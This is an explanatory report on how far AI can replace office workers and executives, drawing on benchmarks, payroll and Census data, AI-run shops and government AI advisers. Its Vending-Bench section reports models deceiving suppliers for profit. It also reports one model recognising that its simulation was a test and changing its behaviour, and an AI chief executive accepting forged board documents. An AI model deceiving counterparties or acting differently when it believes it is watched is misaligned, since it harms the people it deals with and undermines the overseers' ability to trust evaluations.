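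AI's work is hard to check. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no textures, which only someone who opened the 3D file would notice. The Center built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted only 6.3%. It ranked the AI models in nearly the right order but overestimated the newest ones two- to threefold. As long as AI judges make such errors, employers will still have to employ skilled people to review AI's work.

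In programming, AI fails more often on tasks that take people longer, so researchers can summarise its ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Center found no such decline across the freelance projects. AI finished some work in minutes that takes a person hours, but it couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. A forecast that AI will soon handle month-long programming tasks is therefore weak evidence of when it will handle month-long tasks in other office work.

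### Professional tasks in GDPval

AI does much better on GDPval, a test that OpenAI designed around shorter assignments from ordinary professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output, including compliance officers, editors, social workers, shipping clerks and some managers. The tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Experts compare a professional's work with AI's work on the same task and say which is better or call a tie.

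In the original GDPval results, AI matched or beat the professional nearly half of the time. In updated results, the top model did so in roughly 74% of comparisons. The cost of an attempt is probably falling too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra took 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do a digital profession from end to end. A 74% score therefore does not mean that a company could replace 74% of its office staff. A shipping clerk in GDPval might receive the delivery records and write a report on what is missing, but at work she first has to notice that a pallet never arrived, find out whom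 to ask and remember that the supplier has made the same mistake before.

The difference between 74% and 15.8% probably comes more from the type of work than from the standard for success, since both tests count a result as a success if it is as good as a professional's. Many freelance projects require an agent to operate design or video software, which AI still does badly, and the projects take much longer than GDPval's tasks. Most clerks never edit video or build 3D models, so the Remote Labor Index may understate how much of their work AI can do. GDPval probably overstates it, because somebody has already turned a messy job into a clear assignment.

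### What firms report

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. The question used to cover only AI used in producing goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in a later September survey, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to "any of its business functions", according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). Figures from before and after the change are not comparable, because a firm that uses AI only to answer customers' emails could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

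*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the new question and found that 18% of firms were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms tend to be large, so 32% of employees worked for a firm that used AI somewhere.

Growth since then has been steady but modest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports figures between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May, and the July 2026 figure was about 22%.

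Firms have also predicted their own AI adoption well over six months. In early 2025, about 9% planned to be using AI by mid-year, and the Federal Reserve found that the actual rate matched. The firms that Bonney and colleagues studied expected the share to reach 22% within six months, and it did. From December to May, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, so their plans suggested no sudden jump in 2026.

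A firm can answer yes in this survey even if it uses AI very little. A bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that uses AI to process most of its claims, and a yes from either does not show whether anyone lost a job.

### What people hand over to agents

Setting up an agent to do a task repeatedly takes much more commitment than asking a chatbot a question, because someone has to write down the goal and the steps in advance. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) therefore looks at "skills", text files that tell an agent how to do a particular task. People share millions of them on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code.

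The researchers started with 3.8 million skill files from July 2026. They removed duplicates and files that were empty, too vague, not in English or unrelated to work, which left about 888,000. A language model turned each file's description and each of nearly 18,000 O*NET tasks into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the researchers could measure how closely each task resembles the skills people have shared. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by importance as in Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index.

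Lee and colleagues found that the occupations where people delegate the most work to AI are quite different from those that forecasters writing before the age of language models thought most at risk. The pattern of delegation matches AI's technical abilities more closely than it matches what people ask chatbots about. This makes sense if people try chatbots on everything but build agents only for work that AI does reliably.

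Delegation rises with wages among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls as wages rise among those that require a master's degree or more. The researchers found the same pattern in a second collection of skills, from a marketplace run by the AI company Manus. They suggest that the best-paid work may be too hard to specify in advance, or that highly educated professionals have more say over how fast their work is turned into a routine.

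This contradicts the expectation that automation of ordinary jobs starts with the worst-paid work and moves up. A well-paid analyst with a bachelor's degree is more likely than a poorly paid kitchen worker to find a ready-made agent for her tasks. The decline at the top of the pay scale also fits the idea that people in senior positions can keep AI out of their work, though few of the occupations at that level are top decision roles.

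The index is limited because people who publish skills on GitHub are mostly technically skilled early adopters, and a published file may see little use. Its scores also only rank occupations against one another, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' exposure categories do.

### What payrolls show

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's data to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

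Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, while employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The three economists conclude that there is no evidence of widespread job displacement.

Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group's employment is therefore

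0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

of what it would have been if it had kept pace, a gap of 19%. The same measure stood at 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer beginners, not by dismissing more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If AI caused the drop in hiring, its effect is easy to miss, because a company that advertises two graduate positions instead of three has no layoff to announce.

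The losses are also concentrated where people use AI to do tasks outright. The economists used records of conversations with Claude to distinguish this automation from uses where AI helps a person work. An increase of one standard deviation in automation is associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25. A similar increase in the use of AI as a helper is associated with slightly higher growth, by about 2.4 points, for workers aged 41 to 49. The economists suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down and taught, which is most of what beginners have, and complements knowledge that comes from experience.

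The gap is large for the people it affects but small beside the jobs milestone. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022, and growth there was 21 points lower than in the other groups. Even if AI caused all of the difference, the missing jobs amount to at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 1.2%

of the sample's employment in 2022. Adding the slightly slower growth of exposed occupations at other ages would not change the picture much. The milestone is 50%.

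### Other explanations for the young workers' gap

AI may not have caused all, or even most, of the gap. When the first version of the study appeared, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Remote work is another possible cause. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and a company whose experienced staff work from home may find beginners harder to train and so hire fewer of them.

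Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that the suspected cause would affect similarly. The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. It covers firms that have been in the data since 2018.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap (percentage points) |
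|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether people could do the job from home | 17.3 |
| How much remote work the occupation has | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote work and degrees together | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains about 15% of it. In a second sample, of firms present since 2021, accounting for remote work with the same measure reduces the gap only from 19.3 to 18.5 points. Remote work may have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

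Education is a much more serious problem, because holding it constant halves the gap. With all three factors held constant, the gap is 8.0 points with a standard error of 5.7, so the true gap could be zero. The market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. It is equally possible that AI hurts graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case holding education constant removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't separate these possibilities.

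The timing also leaves room for doubt about AI's role. The gap between exposed and less exposed occupations had widened at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, but was back to about its earlier level by November 2022. It has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which favours AI as the explanation, but it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is early for language models to have had an effect, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year.

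### Unemployment and hiring

The November jobs report was weak, but AI is not the obvious reason. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the government revised September and October down by a combined 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. Before the revisions, the reported gain for the first ten months of the year was 861,000 jobs. After the revisions and November's loss, the gain for eleven months is still about 777,000.

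Unemployment can stay low even when hiring almost stops. Fewer immigrants are arriving and many older Americans are retiring, so fewer people are looking for work. The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that some economists think the country might now need close to zero new jobs a month to keep the unemployment rate steady. This is another reason, besides those Chace gives, not to judge automation by that rate.

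AI should affect freelancers early, because a client can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study done with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between kinds of work and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies profit from such projects, and growth in one kind of work doesn't show that it went to the people who lost another kind.

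### Middle managers

Some companies have cut layers of management while telling staff that AI will reduce headcount. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, began asking for fewer managers per employee in September 2024. In June 2025 he told employees that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce within a few years. In October the company announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, partly to remove layers of management. Days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were about culture and that AI was not really driving them, at least not yet.

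Announcements like these are weak evidence of automation. A company that hired too many people has good reason to cite AI rather than overhiring, because investors like to hear that it is ahead in technology. Stronger evidence would be a description of the managers' former tasks and the software that now does them.

Payroll data provide a rough, independent check on whether AI is replacing middle managers. Many middle managers are in their late thirties or forties, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026. That growth would be surprising if AI had been removing managers on a large scale. But the figure covers every occupation in those groups, so a company could have dismissed managers and hired as many engineers of the same age without changing it.

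AI can already do a good part of a manager's paperwork. GDPval includes tasks from administrative services managers and production supervisors. Lee and colleagues found that delegation to agents rises with pay up to jobs that require a bachelor's degree, as many management jobs do. Managers also settle disputes, judge people and take the blame when a team fails, and neither GDPval nor the GitHub index tests whether AI could do these things.

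The longer-term effect on middle management is uncertain. A company that hires fewer beginners will eventually have fewer people to supervise and may need fewer supervisors. But someone who works with AI agents spends less time carrying out each step and more time directing a whole sequence of work, which is a kind of management. The title of middle manager could disappear even as more employees do managerial work.

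### Physical jobs

Robots remain far behind software. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that they still struggle in unstructured environments, which are places not arranged to suit a machine. A factory can bolt a robot to the floor and deliver each part to the same spot, but a hotel cleaner finds the towels, suitcases and furniture in a different place in every room.

The same report lists self-driving vehicles as a notable exception, since companies have deployed them on a mass scale with promising early safety records. Drivers may therefore be the first large group of manual workers that general-purpose AI replaces. But self-driving vehicles still don't unload parcels, and their success on roads is little evidence that AI can do the manual work in kitchens or on building sites.

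So far the AI boom has mostly added physical jobs. American factories cut 113,000 jobs in 2025 but added 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026, and construction firms went from a loss of 4,000 to a gain of 95,000. The Straits Times attributes part of this growth to data centres. Construction spending on them reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the figure a year earlier. These jobs could vanish quickly if investment slowed.

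Without capable robots, the jobs milestone is very hard to reach. In Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, 43.9% of tasks need a human body. Suppose that the same share of ordinary jobs were out of software's reach. Machines would then have to take over

50 / 56.1 ≈ 89%

of all the other jobs to reach half of the total. A share of tasks is not a share of jobs, so the result is only rough. It does show that software would have to replace nearly every office worker if robots replaced nobody.

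### When half of firms will use AI

The Census figures allow a simple projection. The share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, four points in eight months, or six points a year. At that pace it would reach half in

(50 − 22) / 6 ≈ 4.7 years,

which is early 2031.

A small error in the increase would change the estimated wait a great deal. The wait is a little over six years if the true increase was three points instead of four, and less than four years if it was five. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest around the middle and slowly again at the end. Fitting such a curve to the same two figures brings the date forward to about the end of 2029.

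On either date, half of firms using AI would still be a long way from half of jobs being automated. Large firms adopt first, so suppose that the AI-using half employs 70% of all workers. Suppose also that AI does a quarter of the work in those firms, and that employers turn half of the time saved into fewer jobs, using the rest to produce more or to do things they had no time for before. These are invented figures, chosen to show the steps. The share of jobs lost is

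0.70 × 0.25 × 0.50 ≈ 9%.

To get to 50% with the same 70% of workers, the other two numbers would have to multiply to 0.71. That would happen if, for example, AI did 71% of all the work in those firms and employers cut one job for every job's worth of time saved. Today's software could not do that much of the work in a hospital, a warehouse or a restaurant, no matter how many of their owners told the Census Bureau that they use AI.

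## How well AI performs when it runs an organisation

AI can now keep a very small business going for months, and it sometimes makes money. Nobody has yet shown that it can do the job of a minister or a large company's chief executive. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't show whether it can, because they give AI defined assignments, while an executive has to work out what needs doing and then deal with the consequences. A more informative test gives AI a business and some money, and measures how much money is left at the end.

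### A simulated vending machine

The simplest such test is *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, which studies how AI behaves when it runs simulated and real businesses. An AI model gets $500 and a vending machine, and has one year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, orders by email, haggles, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five or six runs.

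The leading scores in late September 2026 come from that leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
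| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

All of these models made a good profit, but a skilled person could probably make far more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a guide to the test, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would end the year with roughly $63,000. The best model therefore earned

(15,515 − 500) / (63,000 − 500) ≈ 24%

of the profit that strong play would bring. The $63,000 is an estimate and not the result of a person who played the whole year. An ordinary shopkeeper who had never seen the simulation might do much worse.

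Newer models don't reliably do better. The GPT-6 version of OpenAI's Sol model earned 50% more than the GPT-5.6 version, but Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than two older Opus models. That drop may be due to chance, since the margin Andon Labs reports for Opus 5 ($2,094 either way) is larger than the $1,947 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Still, forecasters can't assume that every general improvement in AI will make it a better manager.

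### Competition, deception and suspicion

Andon Labs also had GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 run machines at the same location in four games. GPT-6 Sol won three of them. Competition reduced its average balance by 27%, to $10,530. Grok's fell by 25% to $7,930, and Opus's by 12% to $8,094. Some loss was inevitable because the three shared customers, so the figures don't show how well any of them responded to its rivals.

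The models did not collude with each other, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and contradicted suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In an earlier run, Opus 5 invented bids from other suppliers, broke agreements with competing agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

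The scoring encourages models to lie to suppliers, because only the final balance counts. A real supplier who found out could sue or warn other suppliers, and the damage might come long after the year ended. The scores therefore probably overstate how well these models would do in a company that has to protect its reputation. The deception also matters if AI only gives advice, because a chief executive whose adviser lies to suppliers for profit has good reason to wonder when it would lie to her.

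Suspicion can also hurt a business. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 realised that its year of running a vending machine was a test and remembered details from the paper about it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for parts of the test. It haggled weakly, placed only small orders and so never got wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the test's designers had planned for dishonest suppliers and sudden refund demands.

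Simulation results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. The model may act too cautiously, as Fable 5.2 did, or behave better than it would in a real company. If models recognise tests more often, more of the evidence will have to come from real businesses.

### Simulations with human players

*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, a 2024 *Harvard Business Review* article by Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, compares AI with people in the role of chief executive. In the study, 344 people, including students and senior bank executives, each ran a simulated car company over a series of rounds. They tried to make the company as valuable as possible without being fired by its virtual board. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, then played the same game.

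GPT-4o beat the best human players on almost every measure, including profit and market share, but the board fired it sooner. It pushed hard for growth and left little room for error, so it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a Covid-style collapse in demand. The best students were more cautious and lasted longer.

GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its failure does not show that current AI has the same weakness. Later evidence comes mainly from Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up that wants AI to run whole companies. Late in 2025 it published Mini Amusement Parks, a business simulator modelled on the game RollerCoaster Tycoon. People did several times better than the leading AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). Skyfall has since built another test, Morpheus. According to SoylentNews' *Startup Plans to Buy a Company*, the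 company found that existing models get worse quickly when market conditions or customers' behaviour change.

This is much the same weakness as in the Cambridge experiment, but Skyfall sells an alternative to ordinary language models, so it benefits if they do badly.

The Cambridge and amusement park results conflict, probably because the games involve different kinds of work. A player of the car game picks from a limited set of business decisions each round, and AI can analyse those quickly. A park has to be built piece by piece, and an early mistake in one part can spoil later plans for the rest. A chief executive does both kinds of work. Approving a budget is much like playing the car game, but reorganising the company is more like building the park.

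### Claude's shops

AI has had more trouble running real shops, mostly because real customers try to take advantage of it. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claude managed the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy, while people did the physical work.

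Claude at first lost money running Anthropic's store. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, it also had an identity crisis, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. One likely cause is that developers train Claude to be helpful, and a helpful shopkeeper gives customers the discounts they ask for. Little more than a year later, Claude's main fault in a vending simulation was cheating its suppliers. Developers can evidently change how hard AI bargains, but they have not yet made it reliably both tough and honest.

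The second phase went better. Anthropic used stronger models, gave the shopkeeper a system for keeping customer records, and added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared over the phase. Because the models and tools changed together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement. The Decoder reports that legal problems continued and customers still manipulated the shopkeeper.

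Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive to impose discipline. The chief executive cut the number of discounts, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It and the shopkeeper were both versions of Claude, so it shared many of the weaknesses it was meant to correct. A company that has one AI check another could easily have the same problem.

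A similar pair of agents did worse in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where one ran a large vending kiosk and the other acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that they started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business financially. According to the newspaper, reporters presented forged board documents suspending the AI chief executive's powers, and the agents accepted them.

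These shops ran on models from 2025, and current models may be harder to fool. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a larger business, a boutique in San Francisco with a budget of $100,000 and an AI shopkeeper called Luna, which runs mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shop's three-year lease makes it a better test of honest management than a one-year simulation, because a shopkeeper who cheats suppliers in the first year will still need them in the second. The full result won't be known until 2029.

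### Skyfall AI's three businesses

In July 2026 Skyfall announced a much bolder plan to buy a small software or online retail company for up to $1 million, give AI control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and double the company's revenue within six months. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), people would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes.

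By November 9, Skyfall AI had bought three small digital businesses, which a network of AI agents called Steve now runs. Skyfall gave the length of each trial in its announcement, and Stanciuc reports the revenue figures the company shared.

| Business | Time under Steve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | Over two months | Monthly revenue up 127.7% |
| Two | Over two months | Monthly revenue 3% below its level at purchase |
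| Three | One week | Too early to judge |

The first business has already passed the target of doubling its revenue. The second result may be better than it looks, since Skyfall says the business's revenue had been falling for five years and has now stabilised.

One reason for caution is that all the figures come from Skyfall. The announcement measures the first business's growth over the last quarter, but it gives Steve's time in charge as "over two months", so part of the growth may have come before Steve took over. It gives no dollar amounts, and a business with very few customers can double its revenue by finding a few more. Higher revenue also doesn't always mean higher profit, because a company can spend more on advertising than the resulting sales earn. There is no comparison with similar businesses under a new human owner, who might also have found easy improvements.

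Steve has less authority than the July plan suggested. Before acting, it uses a computer model of the business to estimate how each option would affect sales and costs. A separate program checks the chosen action against the owner's rules and allows it, allows it and informs the owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. For example, the owner might let Steve pay refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones. After acting, Steve compares the result with its forecast and adjusts the model.

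The human owner sets the goals and makes the business-critical decisions, so Steve can decide small matters subject to a veto but can at most recommend on large ones. A person who ran daily operations within someone else's goals would be an operations manager, which is an ordinary job by the definition used here, although Skyfall calls Steve the first AI chief executive. If Steve succeeds, that will be evidence for the jobs milestone at least as much as for the leadership milestone. PYMNTS notes that earlier companies with an "AI CEO" also left major decisions to human executives.

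A group of AI agents needs managing even when no people work in it. During a website update, one of Steve's agents, responsible for growth, gave the job to an engineering agent, which sent it back. The two kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access needed to make the change. Steve eventually rewrote its rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. Being able to fix the problem this way is an advantage over human organisations, where people often repeat the same quarrel for years.

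Steve learns from decisions whose results arrive quickly. It has tested different emails to customers and kept the ones that worked best, and it can stop an advertising campaign that brings visitors but few buyers. Because it learns by comparing forecasts with results, it would take years to learn anything about acquisitions or new products. Skyfall has set aside $2 million to buy five more start-ups, which would show whether the first success was luck but would not shorten the wait for those results.

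### Forecasting and persuasion

AI does much better when researchers test single skills that executives need. In 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public tournament in which people and AI systems estimate the probability of events over the next few months. Metaculus, a forecasting website, rewards entrants for giving a higher probability than others to what in fact happens. If one forecaster gives an event 80%, a rival gives it 60%, and it happens, the first gains

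100 × (ln 0.80 − ln 0.60) ≈ 29 points

on the second in that comparison. If it doesn't happen, she loses about 69 points to the rival, so overconfidence costs a lot.

A single win could be partly luck, but it is strong evidence that AI can predict public events about as well as very good human forecasters. Executives, however, mostly need forecasts that compare the results of different choices, such as closing a factory or keeping it open. Someone also has to think of the right questions. Tournaments give entrants precisely worded questions with closing dates, whereas a finance minister may not think to ask about a bank that is about to collapse.

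In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Leaders usually have to persuade people who know them, have their own interests and remember broken promises. Winning over a stranger in one conversation is easier than getting a coalition partner to accept a budget that will lose her votes. Even so, persuasion may matter more than any other skill for the leadership milestone, because an AI that argues better than a minister's human advisers could win most disagreements with them, including some where the advisers are right.

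### What the trials leave out

Executives earn much of their pay in crises, which short trials rarely contain. Suppose that a company faces a threat to its existence once in 20 years. Skyfall's first two businesses had been under Steve for a combined total of about four months, or a third of a year, so the chance that either met such a threat is roughly

0.33 × 0.05 ≈ 1.7%.

Designers can add crises to a simulation, as the Cambridge researchers did, but only ones they think of, and a leader's worst problems are often ones that nobody had prepared for. The AI's training data may also describe events similar to the simulated crises.

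Human opponents also adapt. The *Wall Street Journal* reporters kept trying new tricks until one worked, and they were only doing it for fun. A rival company or a hostile government would have far more to gain. It might even buy access to the same AI model and rehearse against it, which nobody can do with a human chief executive. An AI that negotiates well against suppliers in a simulation could be very easy to exploit once opponents learned how it usually responds.

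These trials hardly test whether an AI can keep people's loyalty. None of Steve's agents, for example, can leak a document or challenge it for the leadership. Skyfall's co-founder Sam Pasupalak describes a chief executive's job as making hundreds of decisions a week with thousands of data points, according to PYMNTS. That description is incomplete for a prime minister, who also has to keep her party together, decide which minister to disappoint, and know who is likely to resign.

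The trials are also too short to show how most strategic decisions turn out. Even the simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 would end before most acquisitions had succeeded or failed.

### An executive's work, part by part

| Part of the work | Best evidence | What AI has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Daily trading | Project Vend, Skyfall | It can make money in very small businesses |
| Predicting public events | Metaculus Cup | It can beat human forecasters on questions that someone else has written |
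| Persuading people | Hackenburg and colleagues | It can outdo experts in experiments |
| Managing money over a year | Vending-Bench 2 | It makes about a quarter of the estimated profit from strong human play |
| Resisting manipulation | Project Vend, newspaper kiosk | Customers and reporters fooled the 2025 models |
| Coping with sudden change | Cambridge experiment, Morpheus | It did badly, though the newer evidence comes from an interested company |
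| Setting an organisation's goals | None; Steve's owner sets them | Not shown |
| Keeping colleagues and allies loyal | None | Not shown |
| Judging decisions that take years to play out | None | Not shown |

A leader who takes AI's advice can make up for some of these gaps herself, for example by rejecting a forged document that fooled the AI. The last gap is different, because long-term decisions are the ones on which a leader would most want advice. AI has no track record on them, though human advisers seldom have one worth trusting either.

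Almost all of these trials leave AI to manage alone, which is harder than the leadership milestone requires. A more relevant experiment would give some executives an AI adviser and others their usual staff, record what each executive intended to do before hearing the advice, and follow the companies for several years. It would show how often AI changes an executive's mind and whether the company is better off when it does.

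## Where AI already takes part in top decisions

No government or large company has published an experiment of that kind, but several have given AI a part in their leaders' decisions. The important questions in each case are what the AI can decide, who can overrule it, and whether anyone knows of a decision it changed. Albania's case is the most famous but one of the weakest.

### Albania's virtual minister

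In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Diella was to manage and award every public tender in which the government hires private companies, according to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025). That would have put AI in charge of a large part of public spending, with at least the fourth degree of involvement, where AI decides unless a person steps in.

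A year later, Diella was doing none of this. It began as a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's website, and as a "minister" it has no staff or budget of its own, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). In September 2026, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of Albania's procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished its technical specifications.

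Rama has also described a much smaller job for Diella than the one Reuters reported. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, which relays an article from *El País*, quotes him as saying that the government does not leave governing or final decisions to Diella. Its task is to process data and supply quick answers, which amounts to being consulted. Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* notes that Rama remains politically responsible for Diella.

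On October 8, 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition members of parliament to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that concern Diella. The court still gave them some of what they wanted by stressing that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026). *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court's full reasons, issued a month later, treat Diella as a tool for processing procurement data and not as a minister in the legal sense, so the rules on who may be a minister don't apply to it. Diella has kept its title largely because the title carries no power. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

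Prosecutors accuse managers at the agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. The agency's director and her deputy were put under house arrest. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella for this. Rama's main argument for an AI minister was that software has no cousins to favour, but the people who choose its data and settings may still favour their relatives. How well an AI adviser's proposals serve the public (α in Aghion and Tirole's model) depends on those people as much as on the software.

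A less famous Albanian plan might affect more decisions. *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes 83 AI assistants that the government expected to have working by the end of 2026, each serving one member of parliament. They are meant to summarise sessions that the member missed and suggest responses during debates. A member who votes after reading such a summary relies on AI to learn what the other side argued.

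### The United Arab Emirates' cabinet adviser

The United Arab Emirates has gone much further. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade* lists the system's tasks as supporting decisions, analysing them in real time and giving technical advice, and does not mention a vote.

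On September 2, 2026 the cabinet launched a more specific system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Its 32 specialised AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each subject before the cabinet, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026) from the state news agency, WAM. The advisers also compare the proposal with practice abroad and with national priorities. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system connects new topics to past cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation on each subject.

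The design is close to the third degree, because AI recommends a decision on everything that reaches the cabinet. But the announcements don't show whether ministers normally follow the recommendations. They give neither the share that ministers reject nor an example of a decision that changed. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), specialists say the system will support ministers without replacing human judgement. These specialists belong to a national training programme, so they are hardly independent, and ministers were always going to keep the formal right to refuse.

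The cabinet approved a second system at the same meeting, for issuing cabinet decisions with AI support so that work continues without interruption. WAM says only that it will operate "within a governed framework". It could be software that writes up and circulates what ministers have already agreed, which is clerical work. Or it could settle routine matters between meetings unless a minister objects. In that case the Emirates would already have a fourth-degree system at the top of government, at least for small decisions.

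An AI adviser could affect policy even if its recommendations never changed a minister's mind. A ministry that knows AI will assess its proposal has a reason to write one that will be rated well, and it may drop a clause likely to be rated badly before any minister sees the draft. Nearly every proposal that reached the cabinet would then have a favourable AI assessment, and nobody could identify a cabinet decision that the AI's advice had changed.

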